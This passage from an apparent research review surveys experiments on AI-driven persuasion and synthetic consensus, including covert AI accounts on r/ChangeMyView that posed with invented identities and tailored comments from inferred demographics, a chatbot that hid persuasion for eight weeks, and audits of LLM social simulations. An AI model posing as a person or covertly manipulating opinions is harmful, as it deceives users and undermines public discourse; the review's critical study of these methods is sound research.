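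The researchers' confederates, who played the part of committed agents, then all switched to a different name, such as "Mary", and kept using it. In the five groups where confederates made up less than 25 percent, an average of only 6 percent of ordinary players were using the new name at the end. In the five groups where confederates made up 25 to 31 percent, at least 72 percent of ordinary players adopted it. In one pair of groups, a single extra confederate determined whether the new name caught on.

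The largest share that failed was 21 percent and the smallest that succeeded was 25 percent, so the threshold was presumably between them, though ten groups are too few to locate it very precisely. The games lasted about 45 rounds on average, and in the researchers' model, the threshold for games that short could be anywhere between 20 and 30 percent.

This threshold is well above the 10 percent of the naming game, probably because people don't decide the way its agents do. Those agents adopt a new opinion after hearing it twice without hearing the old one in between. Centola and colleagues kept the rest of that model but had agents choose the name they had seen most often in their last 12 or so encounters, a rule that correctly predicted about 80 percent of the players' choices. If a quarter of partners say "Mary", a player with this memory has seen "Mary" in most of the last 12 encounters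 only about 1 percent of the time. But those few players then say it too, which makes it more common for everyone else. With this rule, the model's threshold is about 24 percent. The prediction is fairly convincing because the researchers first estimated the length of memory from an earlier experiment.

They don't expect the 25 percent threshold to hold everywhere. In their model, it rises to 40 percent if players remember 100 encounters and falls below 10 percent if a match on the new name is worth twice as much as a match on the old one.

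Political beliefs differ from the names in this game in ways that could change the threshold a lot. Players had no reason to prefer either name except that others were using it, and they lost money whenever they disagreed with a partner. Someone who opposes nuclear power loses no money by disagreeing with a supporter, and probably has reasons that don't depend on how many others agree. The experiment also recorded only what people typed. A player who enters "Mary" to win 10 cents hasn't come to believe anything about the face, so the 25 percent figure concerns conformity more than persuasion.

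### The same arguments from one agent or several

*Multi-Agents are Social Groups* (Song, Tan and colleagues, 2025) tested persuasion more directly. Each of 94 people chatted with one, three or five AI agents about whether to allow self-driving cars on the roads and whether violent video games make young people violent. The agents opposed the participant's view on one topic and supported it on the other.

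All participants read the same arguments in the same order. In the larger groups, the agents took turns presenting them, so only the number of speakers changed. Usman and Williamson made a similar comparison with LLM agents as the audience, but those agents saw one campaign post at a time, while the human participants saw all the speakers in one conversation.

Participants rated their opinions from 1 to 6 in surveys before and after the chats. On average, they moved 0.16 points away from the position of a single opposing agent, but 0.51 points toward the position of three opposing agents. The difference is about 0.7 standard deviations, which is large for such a small change in the setup. But five agents did not persuade people significantly more than one, and the difference between one and three agents appeared in chats about video games but not in those about self-driving cars.

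When the agents took the participant's side, people's views became more extreme by 0.58 points with five agents and 0.13 points with three, but neither group differed significantly from the people who had talked to one agent.

Song and colleagues suggest that five opponents felt so overbearing that people resisted them, a response psychologists call reactance. They didn't test this explanation. With only about 31 people per group and many comparisons, chance could also explain why three agents stood out in one result and five in another.

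The instructions told participants that they would be talking to AI agents. This may be why they didn't find the arguments more convincing when more agents made them, since several agents may run on the same underlying system. They did feel more pressure to agree when there were more agents. In their written answers, 1 of 31 people who talked with one agent mentioned this pressure, compared with 4 of 33 who talked with three and 6 of 30 who talked with five. One compared the five agents to "a high school clique that I wasn't a part of". Some of this pressure came from a host agent that ran the chat. Two participants recalled it pointing out that the other agents all agreed, which an ordinary social media feed wouldn't do.

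A covert campaign hides the fact that one operator controls its accounts, which is the best reason to treat five accounts as one source. It could therefore gain more from apparent independence than these openly artificial agents did. Readers are unlikely to recognize AI posts from the writing alone. In *When Detection Fails* (2025), 250 people tried to tell human posts from those of AI models trained on human writing, and they were right 54 percent of the time.

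### Majorities, dissenters and late converts

*Multi-Agent Consensus as a Cognitive Bias Trigger in Human-AI Interaction* (Lee and Lee, April 2026) reported an experiment that kept the number of agents at three and varied how many opposed the participant. In the majority condition, all three opposed the participant throughout. In the minority condition, one opposed the participant and two were supportive. The shifting-majority condition began the same way, but one supporter changed sides in the third of four rounds of chat and the other in the fourth.

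Each of the 127 participants discussed one factual question and one question about values. They rated their opinion from −50 to 50 and their confidence from 0 to 100 before the chat and after each round. The table gives the main effects on factual questions as Hedges' *g*, the difference between two groups in standard deviations. By convention, 0.5 is a medium effect and 0.8 a large one.

| Comparison | What was higher | Hedges' g |
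|---|---|---|
| Majority over shifting majority | Size of opinion change | 0.68 to 1.06 |
| Majority over minority | Confidence midway through | 0.67 to 0.80 |
| Shifting majority over minority | Confidence at the end | 0.77 |

On questions of values, the differences between conditions were smaller and less consistent, and opinions moved about 7 points less overall. A visible majority may therefore help a campaign more with a claim about a policy's cost than with a claim that the policy is unfair.

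The opinion effect in the table is weaker evidence of persuasion than it looks, because it counts movement in either direction. A participant who reacted against the agents and became more certain of their original view would add to it. When Lee and Lee took direction into account, the difference between the majority and shifting-majority conditions was about 4 points on the 100-point scale and narrowly missed statistical significance. They conclude that agreement among agents matters independently of content, but three opponents also make more opposing arguments than one. Song and colleagues' design is better suited to showing an independent effect of agreement.

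The paper's description of its method doesn't specify what participants knew about the agents' identity, but some participants evidently became suspicious. When agents sounded repetitive or scripted, participants often inferred coordinated pressure and held more firmly to their original view. Others dismissed the agents on their own side as "yes-men" and took the lone dissenter more seriously. The late conversions made some people more confident and others wary of orchestration.

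A dissenter can also weaken a campaign. Sasaki and Inaba (2025), in *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow*, had 480 people in Japan chat with an AI agent that urged them to eat more healthily. In three of the four conditions, a second agent, openly labeled as a dialogue agent, joined the chat as another target of the persuasion. When the second agent remained unconvinced, participants' attitudes improved by 0.36 points less on a five-point scale than with the persuader alone.

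A companion that gave in halfway through did not reliably help the persuader. When the companion first had a friendly introductory chat with the participant, attitudes changed by about 0.27 points more than with no companion, but the difference was not statistically significant. Without that chat, attitudes changed slightly less than with no companion. A companion that gave in therefore made less difference than one that kept resisting, at least for advice that few people would strongly oppose.

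### Feeds and comment sections

Donkers and Ziegler (2025), in *Understanding Online Polarization Through Human-Agent Interaction in a Synthetic LLM-Based Social Network*, had 122 people spend ten minutes on an imitation of X populated by 30 LLM agents. The agents had fixed opinions on universal basic income, a regular payment from the state to everyone. Their discussion was either heated or moderate, and the feed was either balanced or gave one side 70 percent of the posts.

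People who saw the heated discussion rated the debate as much more emotional (Hedges' *g* = 1.53) and as more polarized. Neither the tone nor the slant of the feed had a statistically significant effect on their own opinions. The largest change was a drop in support of 0.41 points on a five-point scale, among people who saw a heated feed slanted against basic income. In the other five versions, the average drop was 0.10 points or less.

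With about 20 people per version, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect. *Human-Agent Interaction in Synthetic Social Networks* (2025), which also had 122 participants, concludes that the tone of discussion did influence opinions, without people deliberately weighing the arguments. Neither result comes from a direct test of a campaign, because the agents argued for both sides and the recommendation system produced the slant.

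A much larger experiment shows that even two comments can matter. In *The Influence of the Vocal Few*, Donati and Song (2026) worked with the racial justice organization Color of Change to show its posts to about a million Facebook users. The posts had no comments, two supportive comments, two opposing ones, or one of each. Real users had written the comments in an earlier phase, and the new readers didn't know they were in an experiment.

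Opposing comments raised reactions, comments and shares by about 43 percent and clicks to the organization's website by 15 percent. Supportive comments had little effect. Donati and Song couldn't tell from the Facebook data whether the extra activity came from people who agreed with the critics or people annoyed by them, so they ran a survey experiment with similar material. In that experiment, opposing comments made attitudes less progressive and reduced donations to the organization by 7.2 percent.

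This is good evidence that a few strangers can influence how readers receive a post. The experiment doesn't show whether two commenters have more influence than one, because every version with comments had exactly two, and it didn't test AI-written comments. But it suggests that a campaign might have more influence if it placed two critical comments under each of many posts than if it posted many comments in a single discussion.

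### Covert accounts on Reddit

In the University of Zurich's secret experiment on r/ChangeMyView, users didn't know that AI was present. Between November 2024 and March 2025, 34 AI-run accounts posted more than 1,500 comments. After the experiment became public, Reddit allowed the forum's moderators to release an archive. Jaidka and Ahmed analyzed it in *How Far Did They Go?* (June 2026).

The lack of consent and the invented personas were not the only ethical breaches. The researchers also broke the forum's ban on undisclosed automation and used other language models to infer users' gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics from their past posts, so that comments could be tailored to them. They told the moderators only after the experiment was over, on 17 March 2025, and the moderators informed users on 26 April. The researchers' extended abstract, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025),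 cites the danger that malicious actors could use AI to manipulate public opinion as a motivation for the work.

The researchers measured success by "deltas", which forum users award to comments that changed their view. According to The Decoder, the accounts earned 137 deltas for 1,783 comments, or about one for every 13. Live Science's *AI researchers ran a secret experiment on Reddit users* reports that, according to a draft of the results, the AI comments were three to six times as persuasive as human ones.

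That ratio is weak evidence about persuasion in general. The people who awarded deltas had come to the forum to hear opposing arguments. Deltas are also awarded publicly, and they don't measure how far an opinion moved or how long the change lasted. Human commenters choose which discussions to enter and how much effort to put in, so their success rate isn't a proper control.

The archive is more useful as a record of what the accounts wrote. Jaidka and Ahmed used a language model to label each of its 1,532 comments. About 43 percent claimed a personal identity, such as a profession or a past trauma, and 65 percent appealed to personal experience that the AI could not have had. Some disagreement or correction appeared in 93 percent. Three-quarters cited outside sources, whereas earlier studies of human arguments on the forum had found appeals to authority in fewer than half of comments. The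 labels don't show which tactics worked. The archive also doesn't indicate which comments were personalized, so researchers can't use it to test whether personalization helped.

The 1,532 comments were spread over 1,515 discussions, which is the most important fact for the study of coordinated campaigns. The accounts had a common operator and purpose, but they almost never appeared in the same discussion, so readers had little chance to see them agree. The experiment therefore repeatedly tested a single hidden AI commenter rather than synthetic consensus.

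### Longer exposure, networks and opposition

Except for the Reddit study, whose accounts were active for four months, the AI experiments described so far exposed each person only briefly. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) followed people for much longer, though it studied a single chatbot. After a four-week introduction, the researchers randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot argued against each user's view of universal basic income whenever the subject could come up naturally. The other two groups used an ordinary chatbot, and one of them then had a single, openly persuasive conversation about basic income.

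The eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, barely distinguishable from zero, compared with 0.36 for the single conversation. In terms of a yes-or-no vote on a monthly payment of $1,500, the effects were about 1 and 21 percentage points.

The difference is partly because 40 percent of the people in the hidden-persuasion group never encountered a mention of basic income, even after the researchers added features that encouraged users to discuss economics. But even if those people didn't change at all, the rest moved by only about 0.06 standard deviations on average, a sixth of the effect of the single conversation. Passing remarks apparently persuade much less than a sustained argument. Weekly surveys showed no clear sign that the effect was building up.

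Campaign accounts can post without waiting for someone to raise the subject, so they may reach people more easily than this chatbot did. But scrolling past a post is more like hearing a passing remark than having a 20-minute discussion, so the shifts that Song and colleagues found are probably larger than the same agents would produce in an ordinary feed.

The effects of a directed conversation can last for weeks. In a separate test, Velez and colleagues paid participants to discuss social media with a chatbot, which presented social media favorably to some of them. Those participants' views of social media became more positive by 0.17 standard deviations, and a gain of 0.10 standard deviations remained three weeks later.

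The designs also mostly prevent people who have changed their minds from influencing others. Donkers and Ziegler gave each participant a separate copy of the platform, and Donati and Song hid new comments so that readers couldn't affect one another. The players in Centola and colleagues' experiment did influence one another, which made a tipping point possible, but they could pass on only a name.

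A few studies have begun to fill this gap:

- Gaubert, Devaux and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Method to Study Opinion Diffusion in Human-AI Hybrid Societies*, placed participants in five-by-five grids, where they chose and revised statements on a polarizing topic over eight rounds. Grids with equal numbers of people and AI agents ended less polarized than those with only people or only AI. The results are preliminary, and the agents weren't campaigning for anything.
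- In *Personalized Large Language Models Can Increase the Belief Accuracy of Social Networks* (2025), many participants chose to follow a bot that promoted accurate answers to political questions. They also connected more with people whose views were closer to the truth. They knew that a bot might be present, but not which account it was.
- Song, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots*, had 83 people prepare for a discussion with a chatbot. Those whose chatbot had consistently opposed them were more likely to change their opinions in the later discussion with a person. That person was working with the researchers, so the experiment couldn't show whether someone persuaded by AI goes on to persuade others.

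None of these experiments tested two organized campaigns against each other. Sasaki and Inaba's results suggest that opposition could matter a great deal, since a single unconvinced companion reduced the persuader's effect without ever arguing for a rival campaign. Real political discussions usually include such holdouts from the start, unless the campaign can silence them.

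## How well LLM simulations match people and survive changes of design

Simulated campaigns can help us learn about people only if the LLM agents change their minds roughly as people do, and if the result holds under changes that shouldn't matter, such as the layout of a persona. A simulation can meet one requirement without the other. It might give the same wrong answer in every version, or match people in a single version by luck.

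### Copies of 391 people

*LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (Pohl, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) compared individual people with LLM copies of them. The study asked 391 people in the UK about universal basic income, penalty shootouts in football and weight-loss drugs. On each topic, participants rated their agreement with a statement from −2 to 2, read three comments from r/changemyview and rated it again. Each LLM copy received its participant's demographic details, personality scores, familiarity with the topic and first rating, along with the same three comments, and had to predict the second rating.

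| Language model | Average size of error | People's average minus copies' average |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.64 | −0.02 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.68 | −0.06 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.73 | 0.07 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.74 | 0.06 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.82 | 0.01 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.90 | 0.12 |

Only Llama's copies had a clear overall bias, with ratings 0.12 points too low on average. For the other models, ratings that were too high and too low nearly canceled out. GPT-5 mini's average rating was almost exactly right, but its ratings for individual people were off by 0.82 points. Some of the errors canceled out between topics, which is a problem for campaign simulations because a campaign usually has one topic.

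The models' errors are hard to judge because the main results don't include the obvious baseline, which is to predict that everyone keeps their first rating. Its average error would equal the average size of people's actual changes. Suppose 60 percent of ratings stayed the same, 24 percent moved by one point, 11 percent by two and 5 percent by three. These shares are invented, but they match the standard deviation of 0.87 that Pohl and colleagues measured in the size of people's changes. The baseline would then miss by 0.61 points on average, less than any of the six models. If only half of the ratings stayed the same, the standard deviation could be similar with an average error of about 0.74, which would put the baseline in the middle of the table. So the main results don't show whether the copies predict better than assuming that the comments change nobody's rating.

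Pohl and colleagues tested what the personas contributed by removing the demographic details, the personality scores or both for three of the models, and found no consistent loss of accuracy. The first rating mattered much more. When the models had to predict it from the rest of the persona, all six got the distribution of first ratings wrong, and their second ratings then differed clearly from people's too.

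The copies also changed their ratings more often than people did, but usually by less, and most models overused the neutral rating. Many small changes can raise the average as much as a few large ones but spread opinions differently, so a simulation could match the average shift without matching the polarization.

The LLM copies did no better than chance at predicting which comments their human counterparts would find most convincing. People disagreed a lot about the comments, so no model could have done very well. But copies run on the same language model mostly agreed with one another, whatever their personas. A simulation that compares two campaign messages might therefore mainly show which one the language model tends to rate as more convincing.

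These results cover a single update that starts from a real person's opinion. In a longer simulation, every later round starts from opinions the agents produced, and Pohl and colleagues warn that errors may build up, a problem they call *simulation drift*. Their test may also overestimate the models' accuracy, since the Reddit comments are public and could have been in the training data, possibly along with other users' reactions.

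### Digital twins and their peers

*Can LLMs Emulate Human Belief Dynamics?* (Proma, Druckman and colleagues, May 2026) reports a similar test with "digital twins", LLM agents that each stand in for a particular person. The human data came from 341 participants in the experiment in which people could follow a bot that promoted accurate answers. They had rated statements about immigration or about oil and fuel from 0 (strongly disagree) to 4 (strongly agree). After each rating they saw other people's answers, could revise their own, and chose whom to follow. The twins went through the same steps with the same information. Their personas contained demographic details and personality scores but no initial opinion, so the twins had to produce one themselves.

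As a baseline, Proma and colleagues split the human sample randomly in half and compared the two halves' first ratings. They used the *Wasserstein distance*, which here is the average number of points ratings would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. The two halves were 0.064 points apart. Across 12 language models, the distance between twins and people ranged from 0.28 to 1.40, so even the closest model was more than four times as far from people as the halves were from each other. The correlation between a person's first rating and their twin's was never higher than 0.31.

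The direction of the error depended on the kind of model. People's first ratings averaged 2.25, compared with 1.45 for models that write out their reasoning before answering and 2.55 for the others. Two-thirds of the statements were false, so the reasoning models may have disagreed more because they were better than people at identifying false statements, which would make them less accurate imitations.

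After seeing their peers' answers, the twins generally changed their ratings more than people did. Proma and colleagues measured conformity by correlating the gap between each participant's first rating and their peers' average with the participant's change in rating. The correlation was 0.32 for people. It was higher for 11 of the 12 models, significantly for eight, and reached 0.55 for Llama 3.2 3B. Qwen3 4B was the exception, at −0.02.

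This is weaker evidence of conformity than it seems, because both quantities subtract the same first rating. A twin whose first rating was unusually low will tend to give a higher one next time, and the peers' average will probably be higher than that first rating too. If twins ignored their peers and picked a new rating at random, the correlation would still be about 0.7, as long as the peers' averages hardly varied. The twins saw their earlier rating, so they were presumably more consistent than that. A control in which they rated the statement again without seeing anyone else's answer would show how much of the correlation comes from peer influence.

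In seven of the nine models that completed this stage, the twins also chose to follow accounts further from their own first rating than people did. In a simulation where agents choose their own contacts, a campaign whose message is far from the agents' views might therefore find followers more easily than it would among people.

Both studies suggest that LLM agents change their opinions too readily, but there is no simple correction. For example, halving every agent's response would make Qwen3 4B, which showed no sign of following its peers, even less realistic. The studies also differ on whether models favor neutral answers. Most of Pohl and colleagues' copies were too neutral, while the reasoning models in the other study most often chose "strongly disagree". The difference in topics may explain this, since a question such as whether penalty shootouts are a good way to decide a match has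 no factual answer.

More information about each person could help simulations match people. Proma and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Joon Sung Park and others, who built agents from interviews with about 1,000 people. The agents reproduced those people's answers almost as accurately as the people themselves did two weeks later. The study tested answers people already held, so it doesn't show that the agents would change their minds when the people would, or for the same reasons.

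### Predicting a user's next comment

Ordinary agents also have to write like people, because other agents read their posts. In *Towards Simulating Social Media Users with LLMs*, Schwager, Münker and colleagues (2026) tested whether small language models could predict how a particular user would reply to a post. The English test set contained 650 users of X. The model received either up to 29 of the user's earlier replies, a short biography that another model had written from those replies, both, or neither.

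The team used the *embedding distance*, which runs from 0 to 2, to measure how much the predicted replies differed in meaning from the real ones. One real user answered a complaint about a pointless meeting with "Story of my life". One version of the model predicted "That is annoying", at a distance of 0.22, and another predicted "You should be grateful you have a job", at 0.58. The table gives the average distances for Llama 3.1 8B before and after additional training on replies by 3,800 other users.

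| What the model received about the user | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.615 | 0.418 |
| Biography | 0.513 | 0.407 |
| Earlier replies | 0.428 | 0.399 |
| Both | 0.420 | 0.397 |

The trained model with no information about the user did about as well as the untrained model with all of it. Giving the trained model the user's biography and earlier replies reduced the distance by only 5 percent. Most of the improvement therefore came from learning what replies on X are generally like. A reader who found the predicted replies realistic could easily mistake this general knowledge for knowledge of the individual.

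Many simulations resemble the biography condition because they give agents only a written persona. Before training, the model's replies in that condition were almost five times as long as real ones. Training was less useful in Luxembourgish, where it made the replies' length and wording more realistic but moved their meaning further from what users had written. All the models had only about 8 billion parameters, so larger ones might do better. The experiment also didn't test whether a model can predict how a user's opinion will change.

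### A favorable result with inconsistent figures

Berjawi, Khatoun and colleagues (2026) report much better results in *Digital Twins for Opinion Dynamics*. They rebuilt two networks of Twitter users, about 700 people discussing COVID-19 and about 500 discussing the 2020 US election. They represented each user with an agent that ran on the small model Mistral 7B and had traits extracted from the user's activity in the first 70 percent of the period. The agents started with the opinions the users held at the end of that 70 percent and influenced one another without further data. The team compared them with the real users over the remaining 30 percent.

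On a scale from −1 to 1, the LLM agents' opinions were off by an average of 0.15 for COVID-19 and 0.12 for the election. The best classical model, Hegselmann–Krause, was off by 0.31 in both cases. If these figures were reliable, they would be strong evidence that LLM agents predict changes in opinion better than the classical models.

However, the figures are inconsistent. Berjawi and colleagues also report the earth mover's (Wasserstein) distance between the simulated and real distributions, which can be much smaller than the average individual error but never larger. If two users hold opinions of 0.2 and 0.8 and their twins hold 0.8 and 0.2, each twin is wrong by 0.6 but the distributions are identical. The distance can't exceed the average individual error because it is the smallest average change that turns one distribution into the other, and changing each twin's opinion to its own user's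 is one way to do that. Yet the reported distances are 0.29 and 0.31, about twice the individual errors or more.

The baselines have a similar problem. In both bounded-confidence models, nobody's opinion changes when ε is zero, so the two should make the same errors. On the election data, Berjawi and colleagues report errors of 0.37 for one and 0.45 for the other. At least one of these figures must be wrong, and both baselines are meant to test whether the twins predict better than assuming no change.

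The team also chose each model's best settings using the same period for which it reported results. That can't explain the whole gap, since Mistral's error on the election data stayed below 0.18 at every setting tried. A more basic problem is that the "opinions" are measures of positive or negative sentiment, so an angry post defending vaccines could count as opposing them.

Even if the reported results are correct, they don't show that the twins reproduce social influence. When Berjawi and colleagues hid the neighbors' posts and opinions, the twins' errors rose to 0.26 and 0.20, still lower than those of any classical model. So at least part of the twins' advantage came from something other than influence between users, and a simulated campaign depends on that influence. The design is good because it uses real networks and holds back a later period for testing, but the errors need to be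 resolved before the result counts as evidence for the method.

### The same persona in another format

Researchers can check a simulation's robustness without human data by changing the simulation and running it again. The first such check in *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (Ye, Cao and colleagues, 2026) uses the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each earns 3 points if both cooperate and 1 point if both defect. If only one defects, that player earns 5 points and the other gets nothing.

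In one study, two LLM agents played ten rounds of a game with the same persona, a strategic player who wants to maximize their own payoff. The study presented this persona as a paragraph, a bulleted list or a table, and ran each version 30 times. GPT-5.2 agents cooperated 76 percentage points less often when the persona was a list than when it was a paragraph. The gap was about 77 points for Claude Haiku 4.5, 36 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and about 1 for DeepSeek V3.2.

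The team found nearly the same gap for GPT-5.2 in an October follow-up, *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (Ye, Cao and colleagues, 2026). Agents whose persona was written as a paragraph cooperated 98 percent of the time, and those whose persona was written as a list cooperated 23 percent of the time. Two researchers who each used only one of these layouts could have reached opposite conclusions about whether GPT-5.2 agents are cooperative or selfish, with no reason to suspect that the layout was responsible.

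Changing the format altered GPT-5.2's cooperation by an average of 27 points against opponents that followed fixed strategies, and by 75 points when two GPT-5.2 agents played each other. The effect was probably larger between two agents because each agent's defections gave the other a reason to defect. For DeepSeek V3.2, interaction made the effect smaller. Testing a prompt on one agent therefore doesn't show how much it will matter in a population.

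The game has little to do with persuasion, but the second simulation in the May paper looked more like a social network. In it, 100 agents with fixed views on regulating AI posted, reposted and replied for 15 rounds. Ye and colleagues measured both the share of interactions between agents on the same side and *stance assortativity*, which is 0 when agents interact regardless of their views and 1 when they interact only with their own side.

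The simulation used three networks that differed slightly in assortativity, the tendency of links to join agents with similar views. Assortativity rose from 0.14 in the most mixed network to 0.29 in the least mixed, and the share of interactions within the same camp rose from 46 to 54 percent. The share also depended on which agents held the best-connected positions. It was 69 percent when opponents of regulation held them and 76 percent when supporters did.

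Ye and colleagues call these polarization measures, but they measure who interacts with whom. Agents couldn't change their views, so polarization in the sense of a spread of opinions stayed the same. The experiment doesn't show how much the same design choices would alter the average shift in opinion that a campaign produces, though it would be surprising if they made no difference.

The October study repeated some of these checks and got different answers. The table gives the changes in stance assortativity with GPT-5.2.

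| Change to the simulation | May | October |
|---|---|---|
| Longer feed | rose by 0.03 | no significant change |
| Agents active more often | no significant change | changed by 0.07 |
| Longer memory | no significant change | no significant change |
| Persona as prose instead of a list | not tested | fell by 0.19 |

The May result for the feed may have been chance, since a single robustness check can fail to replicate and the team ran many comparisons in both May and October without correcting for their number.

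The persona result is more worrying. Writing the personas as prose changed assortativity by more than replacing the most mixed network with the least mixed one had done in May. A researcher who checked only how active the agents were would have missed this, because 99.7 percent of their choices to post, repost, reply or stay silent were the same in both formats. But whom they replied to and reposted was the same only 55 percent of the time.

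### What an audit covers

Ye and colleagues propose TRAILS, the *Taxonomy for Robustness Audits in LLM Simulations*, to organize such checks. It separates changes to the simulated world from changes to how the prompt describes that world. Changes to the world can affect the agents (their language model, persona, memory and way of forming beliefs), their interactions (who can act when, and how an intervention reaches them) or the whole system (its network, feed and population). Changes to the description include a persona's layout, the order of instructions, the choice between synonyms and how the prompt displays past messages.

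The meaning of a failed check depends on the claim. If echo chambers form only in networks where like-minded people are already connected, a researcher can restrict the claim to such networks and may have learned something about the world. Ye and colleagues call this kind of result "scope-limited". They call a result "implementation-sensitive" if it comes from the software, as when echo chambers form only if personas are written as bulleted lists. A claim that holds up under the changes tested is "robust", and one that the tests can't settle is "inconclusive". Ye and colleagues recommend deciding before the runs which changes to test and how much variation in the result to accept.

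The amount of checking should also depend on what the researchers want to claim. Ye and colleagues distinguish three levels:

- An *exploratory probe* suggests a possibility worth studying. It needs only modest checks, but the result shouldn't depend on a single prompt, random starting point or language model.
- A *mechanism claim* explains why an outcome occurs. It needs wider checks on the agents, their interactions, the environment and the measurements.
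- A *policy or intervention claim* evaluates something people might actually do, such as a moderation rule. It needs the most checking, because readers may take the simulated effect as a prediction.

Testing every combination of design choices would take an impractical number of runs. TRAILS has 13 dimensions, one of which is the language model. Testing every combination of just two settings for each of the other 12, with 30 runs per combination, would take almost 123,000 runs per language model. Changing one dimension at a time would take 390 runs but would miss effects that appear only when two settings change together. Ye and colleagues don't expect anyone to test everything, and suggest starting with the choices most relevant to the claim and reporting which ones remain untested.

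Ye and colleagues also address the objections that every method is sensitive to its assumptions and that LLM agents aren't people, however carefully a simulation is checked. They answer that other fields have developed standard ways of handling such sensitivity, and that a result must be stable before it is worth comparing with reality. They accept that even a robust simulation is weaker evidence than a study of people. If training makes all the major language models too agreeable, for example, a campaign's effect could appear with every model and still be larger than it would be on real people.

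### Whether better validation can rescue the method

Maik Larooij and Petter Törnberg made the broader case against relying on these simulations in their review *Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation* (2026). Social scientists had long criticized rule-based simulations for having unrealistic agents and results that were hard to check against data. Larooij and Törnberg argue that language models may make behavior more realistic but add new uncertainties. Ye and colleagues, summarizing the review, list among these cultural biases, random variation, sensitivity to prompts, the effects of safety training and the difficulty of seeing why a model produced its answer. Many studies still rely on judgments of whether the agents seem believable.

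Believability is a poor test of a campaign simulation. A language model is trained on an enormous amount of human writing, so its posts will look believable whether or not the simulated opinions change the way people's do. Schwager and colleagues' comparison shows how believable a model's posts can become when it learns the general style of a platform. Nobody would mistake a rule-based model's output for real posts.

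Jacy Reese Anthis and colleagues are more optimistic in *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (2025). They consider LLM simulations already useful for pilot and exploratory studies, and think the problems preventing wider use can be solved. Two of these problems are that simulated people vary too little and that models tend to tell users what they want to hear.

These positions are largely compatible, since a pilot study only has to help researchers decide what to test on people. They differ mainly on whether the remaining errors will shrink. There is some evidence that they will. Pohl and colleagues' simulated copies of people did much better when given those people's actual first opinions, and within a model family, larger models generally made smaller errors. None of the comparisons with people included the strongest models now available. However, newer and more capable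 models in Pohl and colleagues' study did not consistently do better than others, and none could predict which comments a particular person would find convincing. Training that improves a model's knowledge and reasoning may even make it worse at imitating someone who is misinformed.

For coordinated campaigns, the optimistic view is most convincing when researchers use a simulation to design an experiment. They could find out, for instance, that two conditions differ in how many messages people see before they recruit any volunteers. The view is least convincing when they use a simulation to predict how many points opinion will shift, because that number depends directly on how strongly people respond.

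### Judging a claim about 5 percent bots

Suppose a team simulates 1,000 accounts using one language model, one topic and one network. Fifty of the accounts are bots that always hold an opinion of 100. The average opinion rises from 50 to 60, and the team announces that "5% bots shift opinion by 10 points".

The arithmetic needs checking first, because if the final average includes the bots, the ordinary agents' average is only 57.9. If ordinary agents also drift up to 53 in a matched baseline, the mean shift is 4.9 points, about half of what the team announced. The team also has to say whether it measured posts or private answers.

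Suppose the team has done all this correctly and still finds a mean shift of 10 points. To count as exploration, the result should appear again with different random starting points, a reworded prompt and at least one other language model, though the shift doesn't have to be exactly 10 points each time. If it were 10 points with one model and 3 with another, the team could reasonably say that a small campaign can move opinion in this kind of simulation, and that the size of the effect varies a lot. That would justify a further study, but the team could conclude little from it about any real platform.

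A claim about mechanism needs an explanation that a test could show to be wrong. Suppose the team thinks the bots succeed because many accounts seem to agree independently. Before testing this, it predicts that the shift will stay above 5 points when irrelevant details change, and will fall by at least half when a single account delivers all the messages to the same agents. The results in the table are invented.

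| Version of the simulation | Mean shift toward the campaign |
|---|---|
| Original | 10 |
| Personas as lists instead of paragraphs | 9 |
| Instructions in a different order | 11 |
| Communities more separated | 6 |
| Another language model | 3 |
| Bots argue for the opposite side | 2 |
| One account delivers all the messages | 9 |

The layout of the personas and the order of instructions make little difference to the effect. Separated communities reduce it, so the team should say what kind of network its claim covers. With the other language model, the effect falls below the limit, so the claim can't be about LLM agents in general. The bots do much worse when they argue for the opposite side, which suggests that the original model was already biased toward their position.

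The last row shows that the explanation is wrong. When the agents see the same messages, one account shifts opinion nearly as much as 50 do, so making the accounts look independent adds at most about a point. The bots still moved opinion in the original simulation, but the team would have to look for another reason, such as the number of messages or the quality of the arguments. If a language model had scored the opinions, the team would also need a second scoring method, because two such judges can disagree widely.

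As a forecast, the claim is that real bots making up 5 percent of accounts would move real people by 10 points. TRAILS has no separate level for forecasts, which are closest to policy claims, the kind that need the strictest robustness checks. Ye and colleagues add that generalizing to human behavior requires evidence from outside the simulation.

The team couldn't get that evidence by running its program more often. If the shift has a standard deviation of 3 points between runs, 30 runs give a 95 percent interval of about 9 to 11 points. That interval covers only the randomness within one version of the simulation. Changing the language model reduced the shift to 3 points, far outside the interval. If a fixed rule turns messages into opinion changes, as in IO Factory, the choice of weights in that rule adds uncertainty that more runs can't reduce either.

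The forecast would need starting opinions from the population in question, not from personas. It would also need realistic data on how many people see the bots' posts and how often. The agents would have to respond to such posts as real readers do, on the same topic and over repeated exposures. Their responses would also have to predict readers' responses better than simply assuming that nobody changes their opinion.

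The claimed effect is large enough to doubt even before those tests. If opinions in the population have a standard deviation of 25 points, a 10-point shift is 0.4 standard deviations. That is slightly more than Velez and colleagues achieved with an openly persuasive conversation, and almost 12 times the effect of their eight weeks of hidden persuasion. Bots might persuade better than a hidden chatbot, but the team would have to explain why they should do as well as a direct conversation with every user.

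Finally, the simulation would have to predict the results of campaigns that the team hadn't used to build it, for example in several test communities whose members had agreed to take part. The team would publish its predictions first and compare these communities with similar ones that saw no campaign. If the real shifts were 0, 1, 0, 3 and 1 points, a prediction of zero for every community would be off by 1 point on average. The simulation would need a smaller average error than that before anyone had a reason to believe its figure of 10 points for the next campaign.

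## Campaigns observed on real platforms

Data from real campaigns could supply some of the inputs for a forecast, such as how many accounts an operator runs, who sees the accounts' posts and how often. The available figures often differ a lot from the values used in the simulations. There is much less evidence on whether the campaigns changed anyone's mind.

### Agents that ran their own accounts

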